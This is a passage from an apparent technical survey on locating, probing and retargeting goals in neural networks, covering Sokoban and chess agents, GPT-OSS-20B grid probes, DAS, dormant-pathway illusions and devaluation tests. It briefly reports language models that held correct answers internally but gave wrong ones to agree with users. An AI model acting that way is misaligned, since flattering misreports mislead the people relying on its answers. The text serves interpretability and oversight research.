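The Sokoban studies show where the network keeps its plans, when it forms them and how to change them, but they show less about its goal. Bush and colleagues counted an intervention as successful only if the agent still solved the puzzle, which means pushing the boxes onto marked squares. An agent that competently pushed its boxes somewhere else would be evidence of a changed goal.

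Taufeeque and colleagues found eight channels that mostly track where the marked squares are, though some also track boxes or the agent. Overwriting these channels might send a box to an ordinary square, but this could be because the network now represents that square as marked, while its goal of filling marked squares is unchanged. That goal seems to come from the kernels that start paths at marked squares and those that extend and choose between paths. This looks like a goal distributed across the weights that uses facts about the board computed during play.

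Taufeeque and colleagues make the stronger claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer. They compare the activations in the path channels to a value function, which scores how good each action is. Positive activation spreads from marked squares and negative activation from obstacles, and the network chooses the paths with higher activation.

They acknowledge that the activations differ from an ordinary value function in an important way. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, so a long route was worth less than a short one, but the activations on long routes are no weaker. The network usually takes the shorter route because paths grow only a few squares per tick, so the shorter one connects first and suppresses the longer one. For example, if a path grew by one square per tick from each end, a route of eight squares would join up after four ticks and a route of twelve after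 six.

The preference for short routes thus lies in timing, just as the information in Cummins's fault-finding program lay in the order of its checks. An investigator could read every activation at a single tick and not find it. The researchers used their understanding of this preference to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

The network seems to run an internal search, since it develops alternatives, drops those that fail and picks among the rest. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer also requires an explicitly represented objective function. Whether the network qualifies depends on whether its scores count as one, given that they are spread over dozens of channels and part of the preference is encoded in the timing.

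### Look-ahead in chess, and what can override it

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) had already found signs of planning in a chess network, which they described in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the network that suggests moves for Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program, and ran it without the program's usual external search. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so the researchers could follow information from square to square.

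The test used puzzles that this network solved but a weaker version did not. A probe predicted with 92% accuracy where the player's second move, the one after the opponent's reply, would land. The same probe on an untrained copy of the network reached 15%.

Activation patching showed at which layers this information mattered. Changing the layer 10 activations at the square where the later move would land typically did as much damage as lowering the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Changing those at most other squares did much less damage. After layer 12, the square where the immediate move would land mattered most, and the researchers found an attention head that carried information from the later square to the earlier one. They had not tested whether the network compares different lines of play.

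In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that it does. When he disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often switched to another. He also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, though the last of these were hard to decode. The results depended heavily on the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the opponent immediately captured the piece that had just moved. A curve averaged over all positions could therefore mix several processes with different timings.

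A network may find the right move in an intermediate layer and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and let the network's own output stage pick a move. This method, the logit lens, requires no new training, so it avoids the problem of a probe that does its own planning. They found thousands of puzzles in which an intermediate layer picked the right move but the full network picked a different one.

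The network apparently found the forgotten solutions and then discarded them. A right answer can turn up by luck when there are 15 chances to find it, but 63.4% of these solutions survived until the network's last processing stage, and tests like those of Jenner and colleagues found the usual signs of look-ahead in these puzzles.

To see why, Sandmann and colleagues measured what each layer favoured. For a quality c of a position, such as the safety of the player's king, they calculated

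Δcₗ = Σₘ πₗ(m) · [c(after move m) − c(now)],

where πₗ(m) is the probability of move m according to layer l. Suppose an attack lowers king safety by 10 and a quiet move raises it by 20. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a score of −1, while one that gives them 0.2 and 0.8 has a score of 14. In Leela, the late layers shifted towards safe moves. Steering the activations at layer 13 away from one such preference recovered 71.7% of the forgotten solutions. On a general set of puzzles, it solved 519 that the network had previously failed and lost 129 that it had previously solved.

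This is closer to following a goal than decoding a single future move is, because it measures which outcomes the network favours at each layer. An investigator who stopped at a middle layer would have described the network as a more aggressive player than it is. Someone still has to choose which qualities to test, and the researchers haven't worked out how the network implements its preference for safety.

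### A language model before and after it reasons

Language models write one token at a time, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models selected later outputs before generating the tokens in between. If a model chose a rhyme before starting a line of verse, for example, researchers might be able to detect it at the previous line break. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the published explanations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku apply only to the prompts that researchers examined, so the timing in one poem may not hold for another. Later layers can also replace an answer, as in chess-playing networks. Sandmann and colleagues cite cases in which language models had the correct answer in their middle layers but gave a wrong one, either because they had seen false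 examples or to agree with the user.

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid showing the walls, the model's position and a goal square, and asked for one move at a time. The model reasoned in writing before each move.

They first studied the model's behaviour. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a grid contained a key but no door to unlock, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its tendency to move towards keys is more like a lasting preference than its pursuit of the goal square is, because the prompt tells it to reach that square.

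They then trained probes at layers 7, 15 and 23 on activations from the last few tokens before and after the model's reasoning. The map probes took the activations and a cell's coordinates and predicted what the cell contained. At layer 15, before reasoning, an MLP probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units identified roughly 70 to 76% of cells correctly. A linear probe identified only 39.1% correctly on grids where the MLP probe reached 75.7%. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly.

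This comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a linear probe with these inputs couldn't decode a map from the activations, whatever the map's format. Its score for "goal rather than open floor" has the form w·a + αx + βy + b, where a is the list of activations and (x,y) is the cell. The activations change the score by the same amount for every cell, so if the probe ranks (3,4) above (8,2) on one grid, it must do so on every grid, wherever the goal is. A fairer test would give the linear probe separate weights for each cell.

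The MLP probe found most goal squares but also labelled many nearby cells as the goal. The researchers see this as a sign that the model's own map is coarse. The probe's training may also have contributed, because it included rare and common types of cell equally often. On an 11 × 11 grid, a probe that finds the goal but mislabels 5% of the other 120 cells will mark seven cells as the goal, six of them wrongly. But the cell the probe rated most likely was less than two squares from the true position on average, even on the largest grids.

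The researchers used a separate set of probes to predict the model's next ten moves. These probes were small transformers that could have worked out a route themselves, so the researchers took two precautions. They made each probe output all ten moves at once, so it couldn't use its early guesses to continue a route, and they compared probes with one, two and four layers.

| What the probe predicts | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
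|---|---|---|
| Contents of each cell (MLP probe) | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next move (one-layer probe) | 45.5% correct | 50.6% correct |
| Next move (two-layer probe) | 41.5% correct | 66.49% correct |
| Distance to the goal (MLP probe) | Off by 3.16 steps | Off by 2.67 steps |

After reasoning, the map is harder to read with a probe, but the next move is easier to read. For plans of five or more moves, the two-layer probe did better before reasoning, though it predicted all of the first five moves correctly only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would almost never get all five right, but a probe that had only learned that the model often repeats a move would also do better than that.

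The two-layer probe did better than the four-layer one after reasoning. The researchers take this as evidence that the probes weren't solving the grids themselves. It is some evidence, but the four-layer probe may also have done worse because it overfit, since the probes had only 3,000 training examples.

The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the surroundings towards the next move. Alternatively, the model may no longer need the map at the tokens they recorded, because the grid is still in the prompt and attention heads can retrieve parts of it when needed. The same may be true of the move. The model has usually chosen one by the end of its reasoning, yet the best probe still missed it a third of the time, perhaps because the model copies the move from its written reasoning only when it writes the answer.

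The decoded map might also explain the model's mistakes, if the model chooses sensible moves based on an incorrect representation of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one, ranging from 37.4% on the grids with the most walls to 88.4% on fairly open ones. But moves are also more likely to match by chance on open grids, where a goal in a random place would make any particular move optimal almost half the time. Testing how many mistakes a map decoded from a different grid could explain would help show how much of the match is due to chance.

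The decoded maps fit the model's behaviour slightly less well than the real grids did. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the real grid. The researchers attribute the gap to choosing only one position each for the agent and the goal, even when the model's map is blurred. Allowing several candidate positions made the decoded maps fit better than the real grids, but it also gave each move more chances to count as optimal.

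Finally, the researchers tried activation patching on small grids. They moved either the agent or the goal square so that the best move changed, then copied activations between the two runs. Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once changed it, but only when applied to the tokens that describe the grid or to the token just before the move. In 144 control runs, where both versions of the grid called for the same move, patching never changed the move, so the patches weren't simply breaking the model.

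The researchers interpret this as a sign that the information is spread across layers, and say they have not established a causal link between what their probes decode and what the model does. Patching every layer at all the grid tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, and patching every layer just before the move largely replaces its decision. We can therefore learn little from these successes about where the model stores the goal square's location. The failures are also hard to interpret, because the model may have copied the location to other tokens before the patched layer. A more informative experiment would change several layers together and leave the rest of the run alone.

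## Changing many components together to test for a goal

To test whether several components jointly represent a goal, an investigator can change them all at once and check whether the network now pursues a different goal.

### Swapping a goal between two runs

The test needs a base run, which the investigator alters, and a source run, which supplies the new activations. The two should differ only in goal. For a maze agent, the exit might be in the north-east corner in the base run and in the south-east corner in the source run. The investigator copies the activations of a chosen set of components from the source run into the base run, then lets the agent continue. If the set carries the goal, the agent should now head for the south-east corner. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) call this kind of activation patching, in which the investigator predicts the result, an interchange intervention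 in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

Pairs of runs in the same maze are good for finding a set of components, because only the goal can explain a difference between the runs. But copying a move from one run to the other could look like changing the goal, just as copying an answer could when two prompts shared a list. The investigator should therefore confirm the set on pairs of runs in mazes with different walls.

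She should also follow the agent to the end of the maze and count how often it keeps its old goal, reaches the new one by a sensible route, or does neither. If it often does neither, the swap has damaged its competence.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, the share of swaps after which the network does what the hypothesis predicts. For n pairs of runs, it is

IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[N(bᵢ; S ← sᵢ) = A(bᵢ; g ← sᵢ)].

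Here bᵢ and sᵢ are the base and source inputs of pair i. N(bᵢ; S ← sᵢ) is the network's output on bᵢ when the components in set S are set to their values from the run on sᵢ. A is the algorithm the investigator thinks the network implements, and A(bᵢ; g ← sᵢ) is its output on bᵢ when its goal variable g is set to its value from the run on sᵢ. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't.

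Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a two-neuron network that outputs "yes" only if both its inputs are 1. Suppose "yes" means that an agent opens a door. The first input, p, is 1 if the agent wants what is behind the door, and the second, q, is 1 if the door is unlocked. The neurons are h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and the agent opens the door if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8.

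An investigator might guess that h₁ encodes whether the agent wants the door. She takes a base run with an unwanted, unlocked door (p = 0, q = 1) and a source run with a wanted, unlocked one (p = 1, q = 1). Copying h₁ from the source run into the base run changes it from −0.34 to 0.60. The total becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the door stays shut, although an agent that now wanted the door should open it.

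There are four possible inputs and so sixteen pairs, and the guess about h₁ gives the right output in fifteen of them. That is an IIA of 15/16, or 0.94, but changing nothing would score 12/16. In twelve pairs, the swap shouldn't affect the output, either because the door is locked or because the two runs have the same want. The guess gives the right output in three of the four pairs where the swap should change it. Investigators should report the score on such pairs separately, since the other pairs can hide a failure.

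### Adding components one at a time

The simplest way to choose a set is greedy addition. The investigator tests every component, keeps the one that helps most, tests each of the others alongside it, and repeats. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) chose neurons this way, at each step adding those that brought the network's output closest to the algorithm's. Choosing 50 attention heads out of 1,000 takes 48,775 tests, about a tenth as many as testing every pair of heads.

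Greedy addition can miss an OR gate, such as two heads that can each keep the agent heading north, because swapping either head alone does nothing. A backward search, which starts with every component swapped and restores one at a time, would find them. But it misses two heads if swapping either one is enough to send the agent south, so both searches are worth running.

When many heads each contribute a little, no single swap will change the agent's move, so the search should measure the difference between the network's scores for the two moves instead of counting changed moves.

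### Learning a sparse mask

A learned mask chooses all the components together. Each component j gets a mask value mⱼ, and its state in the altered run becomes

state ← mⱼ × source state + (1 − mⱼ) × destination state.

The destination run is another name for the base run. A value of 1 swaps the component and 0 leaves it alone. Sen Sharma and colleagues found their 79 filter heads this way. They trained the mask on 1,024 examples to raise the model's score for the item that met the transferred criterion, lower its scores for the other items, and select only a few heads. One loss with these properties is

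L = −log[exp(z\*) / Σ꜀ exp(z꜀)] + λ Σⱼ mⱼ,

where z\* is the score of the item that the model should now choose, z꜀ is the score of each item c in the list, and λ is the penalty for each selected head. Gradient descent can't adjust a value that is only ever 0 or 1, so researchers commonly let mask values vary between the two during training and round them afterwards.

If the penalty is too large, the trained mask can miss a distributed goal. Suppose swapping 100 heads reduces the first term of the loss by 3, with each head contributing 0.03. With λ = 0.05, selecting all of them adds a penalty of 5, which is more than the reduction, so the best mask is empty. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is only 1, and the best mask contains all 100. An investigator who tried only the larger λ would conclude that no set of heads carries the goal. She should train masks with several values of λ and plot the IIA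 against the number of components selected.

A mask may also leave out spare copies of the goal. If 20 heads are enough to redirect the network, the penalty discourages selecting another 20 that carry the same goal. The selected set can change the goal but may omit many of the components that hold it, and ablating the set could leave the goal intact because of self-repair.

Greedy addition and masks both swap whole components. In the door example, each neuron mixes the want with the state of the lock, so swapping whole neurons cannot change one without the other.

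### Learning a rotation

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, gets around this by changing the coordinates in which it describes the activations. For the door network, the right change is a rotation by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂.

This gives y₁ = p and y₂ = q, so the want now has its own coordinate. The investigator rotates the activations of both runs, copies y₁ from the source run into the base run, and rotates the result back. The output is then correct in all sixteen pairs.

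In a larger network, nobody knows the rotation beforehand. DAS starts with a random one, swaps the first k rotated coordinates in many pairs of runs, and uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions. The training objective is usually the cross-entropy, −Σ log P(predicted output after the swap). The network's weights stay fixed. If training succeeds, the rotation turns a goal spread over thousands of neurons into a few numbers that a researcher can copy or overwrite.

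Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that reads four objects, w, x, y and z, and decides whether both pairs match or both differ, that is, whether (w = x) = (y = z). They compared several hypotheses about the facts it computes on the way. These are the IIA scores for a network with 16 neurons per layer, where guessing would score 0.50:

| Hypothesis and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
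|---|---|---|---|
| Both "w = x" and "y = z", with DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Only "w = x", with DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Only which object w is, with DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Both "w = x" and "y = z", best group of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The researchers scored each rotation on its own training data and reported the best of three runs, so the DAS figures are somewhat inflated. Still, the gap between 1.00 and 0.60 in the first layer is large, and a search restricted to groups of neurons would have missed the structure. The third row shows that DAS didn't succeed with every hypothesis.

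In their second experiment, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 on a part of layer 9 in BERT, an older language model. This part seemed to hold whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A second rotation then split it almost perfectly into two pieces, each of which identified one of the words. BERT was storing the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. Similarly, a rotation that redirects an agent may have isolated the facts from which the agent computes its goal, rather than the goal itself. In the deriving agent, for instance, swapping the position of the entrance would change the destination as reliably as swapping the destination itself.

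The original version of DAS requires the investigator to choose k, the number of coordinates to swap, by trial and error. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this search with a learned mask over the rotated coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form, in which any invertible function can replace the rotation and some coordinates are set aside for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

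Researchers still have to choose the right activations for DAS to search. A rotation matrix for BERT's 768 activations at one token has 589,824 entries. A matrix for 20 tokens together would have about 236 million, so Geiger and colleagues searched only one token. If a goal is spread over many tokens or layers, each search might capture too little of it to redirect the network. DAS also needs a prediction for every pair of runs, so it can only test goals that somebody has thought of.

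### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

Mini and colleagues made one of the first serious attempts to retarget a trained network. Their mouse was trained in mazes where the cheese was always within the top-right five-by-five squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner. Three distances predicted which it would choose with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. One was the straight-line distance between the cheese and the point where the two routes split, which shouldn't matter to an agent that only counts steps. Seeing cheese nearby may have worked as a query that triggered one of the mouse's goals.

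The researchers picked out the eleven cheese-tracking channels by eye. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze. Their simplest edit set one activation in one channel to +5.5, at the position where they wanted the mouse to go, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese.

To measure success in mazes without cheese, they took the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to a square. For a path of t steps, this is

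P = [π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t),

where π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability of the correct move at step i. The averages reported earlier, 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all eleven, look close, but the difference builds up over a path. At those rates, the mouse would complete ten steps without a wrong move about 1.3% of the time in the first case and 2.6% in the second. Both figures are low partly because the measure gives no credit to a mouse that takes a wrong turn and recovers.

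The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. The researchers found no edit that let them send the mouse to whichever square they chose.

They also tried adding and subtracting whole patterns of activity. To make a "cheese vector", they recorded the activations in a maze with cheese and subtracted the activations recorded in the same maze without cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner had an effect only when added, drawing the mouse towards the corner. If either vector had measured how much the mouse wanted something, one would expect adding and subtracting it to have opposite effects.

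In most of the mazes they examined, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese positions in the two mazes were within about two squares of each other. The edits therefore seem to change the cheese location that the network represents, but not its tendency to approach cheese. This gives useful control over a fact that the goal depends on, but it falls short of what Wentworth wanted, because it couldn't make the mouse seek a red gem unless the network could be made to treat the gem as cheese.

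### Grafting goals into a small agent

*Searching for Goals*, a blog post inspired by Wentworth's proposal, describes an attempt on an agent with a more complex task. The agent was a transformer with about five million weights, trained for a billion steps to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters, and many achievements depend on earlier ones. The author hoped this would encourage long-range reasoning that could serve many goals.

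The first attempt used the agent's activations. Linear probes on them could predict which of several candidate goals the agent was pursuing, but probes on the raw observation did about as well. Adding the probes' weights to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals. The post concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The probe comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the observation usually made the next goal obvious, and the baseline probes were already so accurate that even a real goal representation could have improved on them only slightly. A fairer test would use moments when the same observation could lead to different goals, depending on what happened earlier.

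The second attempt changed the weights. The author trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, with a strong penalty for changing the weights. The author then copied the most-changed weights into the original agent and measured the new reward it earned over 1,000 episodes. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights, or 0.01% to 1%, was enough to make the original agent do as well as the retrained one.

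A similar method failed in *Trying to isolate objectives*, but that experiment had a different aim. It tried to produce an aversion by reversing a change in the weights, whereas the Craftax grafts only had to carry over a behaviour that training had just strengthened. The penalty also kept the number of changed weights small.

The post interprets the grafted weights as strengthening "goal-conditioned reflexes", such as attacking a nearby cow. It found no general mechanism that could be directed at an arbitrary goal, and no sign of long-range reasoning that could be retargeted. The reflex interpretation fits the results well, but testing for long-range reasoning requires a task on which reflexes would fail. For example, the researcher could put the cows behind water and see whether the grafted agent collects material for a bridge before any cow is visible. If it did, a small change in weights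 would have redirected a plan.

### Effects that the network doesn't normally produce

Both attempts raise the question of whether an intervention reveals a mechanism or creates one. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how DAS and similar methods can create an effect by activating a dormant pathway, a route to the output that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

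A toy network with three neurons shows how this happens. The network copies its input x into the first and third neurons, so its state is (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. Only the third neuron carries the input to the output. The first also varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second is always zero, although changing it would change the output.

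The state is (0, 0, 0) in a base run with x = 0 and (1, 0, 1) in a source run with x = 1. If the search settles on the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third neuron, swapping the activations along it changes the base state to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The output becomes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, as if the input had changed. The intervention scores perfectly without touching the third neuron, which normally carries the information to the output. It reads the difference between the runs from the first neuron, which nothing uses, and writes it into the second, which is normally 0.

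Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model that had to work out which of two people received something. They trained a direction in one MLP layer at the last token. Its disconnected part distinguished the two kinds of sentence much better than the part that affected the answer. According to figures quoted in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), swapping this direction reduced the model's preference for the original name by 46.7%, while swapping the entire layer did not reduce it. Swapping 100 dimensions instead of one did not remove the illusion.

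Some of the researchers behind DAS disputed this interpretation, arguing that such effects can still be meaningful. Somebody who only wants to steer a network may not mind using a dormant pathway, as long as it works reliably, but the result can't be used to find which goal the network had before the intervention, because the network wasn't using that pathway. Makelov and colleagues considered the residual stream less prone to the illusion than MLP layers, and they validated one direction in the residual stream.

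Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that dormant pathways are an extreme case of a more general problem. They compared swapping a learned direction with swapping the whole state at the same place. Swapping the direction often had the larger effect, even though the whole state includes that direction.

Their explanation is geometric. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the direction in which the output is most sensitive to changes. For small changes, swapping the whole state changes the output by w·Δ, and swapping only the part along a unit vector d changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole state has an effect of 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, because it also moves the state along the second coordinate, where the source and base states are the same. Swapping along the perpendicular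 direction has an effect of −0.21 and would cancel that movement, but DAS leaves this part out. If w is (0, 1) instead, swapping the whole state has no effect but swapping along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is the dormant pathway again.

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the effect grows, so training with it favours directions whose effect exceeds that of replacing the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 language models on 90 tasks. They intervened just before the output, where swapping the whole state must have exactly the same effect as replacing the input. A single direction could exceed this effect in 1,124 cases, and DAS with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the input, depending on the model. When they changed only the training objective, to a squared error that penalised any departure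 from the effect of replacing the input, the median difference fell to 3%.

The results were similar inside the network. In a movie review, swapping the whole state at the word "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while swapping only the learned direction produced 86%. Most of the excess vanished when the researchers held attention fixed, because swapping the direction had made the last token attend more to that word. An investigator who trusted the learned direction would conclude that layer 10 still carried the sentiment at that word, although in the unaltered network the information had mostly moved elsewhere by then.

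Their remedy is to measure the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place and report the learned effect beside it, which takes only a few extra runs. For a distributed goal, though, a small whole-state effect could mean that copies elsewhere are preserving the old goal. Tanyel and Ayvaz partly allowed for this by also swapping each place together with one other part of the sentence, which made little difference to their results. That test could still miss a goal with copies in five places, so the comparison should include swapping all the suspected copies at once.

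### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

The other main objection concerns the mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. DAS allows only rotations. A goal with a more complicated format might need a more flexible function, but Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted functions can match any algorithm perfectly to any network that performs the task.

The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has a state that produces it. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then identify both inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose a state that makes the network give that answer. The network would pass every swap test, even though the mapping, rather than the network, computed the answer.

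This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network and repeated the test on the two pairs of objects. The IIA was over 80% even when the network being tested had random weights. They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on working out who received something. The mapping reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models, which can't do the task. In the model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer mapping was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

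An obvious way to address this problem is to restrict the mapping. Scores with rotations followed the 410-million-weight model's own performance much more closely, and came near to perfect only once the model was fully trained. But the researchers could give no formal reason to prefer rotations, which sometimes still scored higher than the model itself, so the rotations may also have learned part of the task. Geiger and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in 2023. On small random networks, DAS did no better than chance, but its score rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the 16-number input. A wide enough layer contains many accidental mechanisms, and a rotation can isolate some that behave as the hypothesis predicts.

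A better reply is to test generalisation. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its IIA was low. It had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than how the model represents their order. The mapping had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem.

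### Controls for a claimed goal

The first control is to swap random sets of components of the same size, as Mini and colleagues did with channels. Replacing the cheese-tracking channels with activations from another maze changed the mouse's move probabilities by an average of 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes and 1.26% when its location was random. Replacing eleven random channels changed them by 0.60% and 0.54%. Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location was random, though the difference was modest.

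Random sets are a much weaker baseline for DAS. By the geometry above, the effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state. In a state of 896 numbers, the average direction therefore has 1/896 of the total effect, and almost any trained direction will beat that. The investigator should also repeat the whole search with the source runs' goals shuffled, so that the target of each swap is an arbitrary goal. If training still finds a direction that works, the method is flexible enough to succeed without a goal representation.

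She should run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, giving the search the same number of coordinates and the same amount of training. A successful swap there is a more serious problem than a successful probe, because the untrained network has no goal to transfer. As with probes, passing this control is not enough.

The investigator should start with a simple mapping. She can try whole components first, then a rotation with one swapped coordinate, then rotations with more. At each stage, she should report the scores for both the trained network and the untrained copy. If a more flexible mapping raises both scores by the same amount, the mapping has probably added its own computation. If only the trained network's score rises, the goal may have a more complicated format.

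Testing on held-out goals is the hardest control to pass by accident. Suppose the investigator trains a rotation on agents heading for three corners of the grid, (10,10), (10,1) and (1,10). She can then swap in activations from runs towards (1,1) and (3,7), in mazes not used in training. The agent should head for the new goal if the rotated coordinates hold a destination, but probably won't if the rotation only triggers three familiar routes. She should also change the task, for example by blocking the direct route after the swap, to see whether the agent finds another way to the new goal.

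No single score is conclusive, but some combinations are much more convincing than others. If swapping a small set of components redirects the agent to unseen destinations in 80% of runs, swapping the whole state does so in 85%, and swapping a set found the same way in an untrained copy almost never does, the small set very likely carries the destination. If the small set scores 98% on familiar destinations and the whole state only 20%, the swap may be activating a dormant pathway, and the investigator should check for this before claiming that the set carries the destination.

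## Inferring goals and world knowledge from responses to changed tasks

Swapping activations requires access to a network's internals and some idea of which components to swap. An investigator who has neither can change the task and observe how the network's behavior changes. These tests work whether the goal is stored, distributed or computed on demand, because they don't depend on where the goal is. For the same reason, they can't identify which part of the network to edit.

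### Making an outcome worthless

Psychologists use reward devaluation to find out whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome or out of habit. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar. The experimenter then feeds the rat sugar away from the lever and makes it ill, so that it no longer wants sugar. If the rat hardly presses the lever when it returns, it has combined two facts it learned separately: the lever produces sugar, and sugar is now bad. If it presses as eagerly as before, its pressing no longer depends on how much it wants sugar.

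During the test, the lever delivers nothing. Otherwise, even a rat acting from habit could learn from a few unpleasant mouthfuls to stop pressing.

The two kinds of rat correspond to two ways of valuing an action. An agent that caches values stores a number Q for each action and updates it after each try by the rule Q ← Q + α(r − Q), where r is the reward it just received and α is the learning rate. If Q is 1 and α is 0.1, Q is still 1 at the first press after the devaluation and falls below a half only after seven presses with no reward (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). An agent that computes values when it needs them might use Q = P(sugar | press) × v(sugar), where v is what sugar is worth. If the probability is 0.9 and v drops from 1 to 0, the value of pressing drops from 0.9 to 0 before the agent presses again.

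Cached values are easy to confuse with stored goals. The storing agent in the maze has a stored goal but computes the value of each step as needed, while the summing agent has cached values but no stored goal. Devaluation can distinguish these two agents, but it can't distinguish the storing agent from the deriving agent, since both compute values when they need them.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes devaluation with a slightly different example, in which an experimenter moves the water in a maze. If the rat stops going to the old location after very little training, psychologists take this as evidence that it represents a goal. But moving the water changes a fact about the world, while spoiling the sugar changes what an outcome is worth, and an agent could respond to only one of these changes. For example, a cheese-seeking mouse network can respond when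 the cheese moves, but nothing in its input could show that cheese had become worthless.

Devaluation is in one way easier to interpret in a trained network than in a rat. If the weights no longer change, values cached in them can't adjust, so an immediate change in behaviour must come from computing with the new information. The difficulty is making sure the network takes in that information. Suppose the purchasing assistant learned to favour one supplier while that supplier was the cheapest. The investigator can give it a price list in which the supplier's price has tripled, then ask which supplier is cheapest before asking it to choose one. Without this check, an assistant that misread the list would look as if it were acting from habit. In other runs, she can add equally prominent but irrelevant news about the supplier, such as a new logo, to see whether merely mentioning the supplier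 changes the choice.

The answer may be a matter of degree. If the assistant chose the supplier 90% of the time before the price rise and 40% afterwards, it has used the new price, but something else still makes it more likely to choose that supplier. Comparing the 40% with how often it chooses an unfamiliar supplier at the same high price would show how large this effect is. If it chooses the unfamiliar supplier 5% of the time, the 35-point difference probably comes from habit or from a goal other than saving money. GPT-OSS-20B's detours to a key that had no door to unlock look like a similar mixture.

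### Asking for two goals at once

Abel and Ho argue that goals are compositional, meaning that they combine with other goals and new knowledge to change behaviour systematically. Somebody who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury will still practise, but will lengthen her runs only gradually. If she then learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start stretching without needing a reward for it. An investigator can test a network for this by giving it together two goals that it has pursued only separately.

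Abel and Ho illustrate what failure would look like with a rat that has learned two tasks. In one, it collects a small blue cheese and a big yellow one. In the other, it collects a small pink cheese and the big one. Suppose the rat starts at (0,0), with the blue cheese at (5,5), the pink one at (5,−5), the big one at (10,0), and no walls. The rat begins the first task by heading diagonally up and the second by heading diagonally down. If it now has to collect all three cheeses and averages its two habits, it walks straight ahead and misses both small ones. A rat that combined the goals would visit one small cheese, then the other, then the big one.

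Adding up cached values doesn't work either. If the value of a position is minus the distance the rat still has to walk, each task has its own set of values. The sum of the two sets is highest all along the line between the small cheeses. A rat that followed the sum would walk to (5,0) and stop, because no move from there raises the total. An agent like the summing agent might therefore do perfectly on each goal alone and fail on the combination, even though its components combine by addition.

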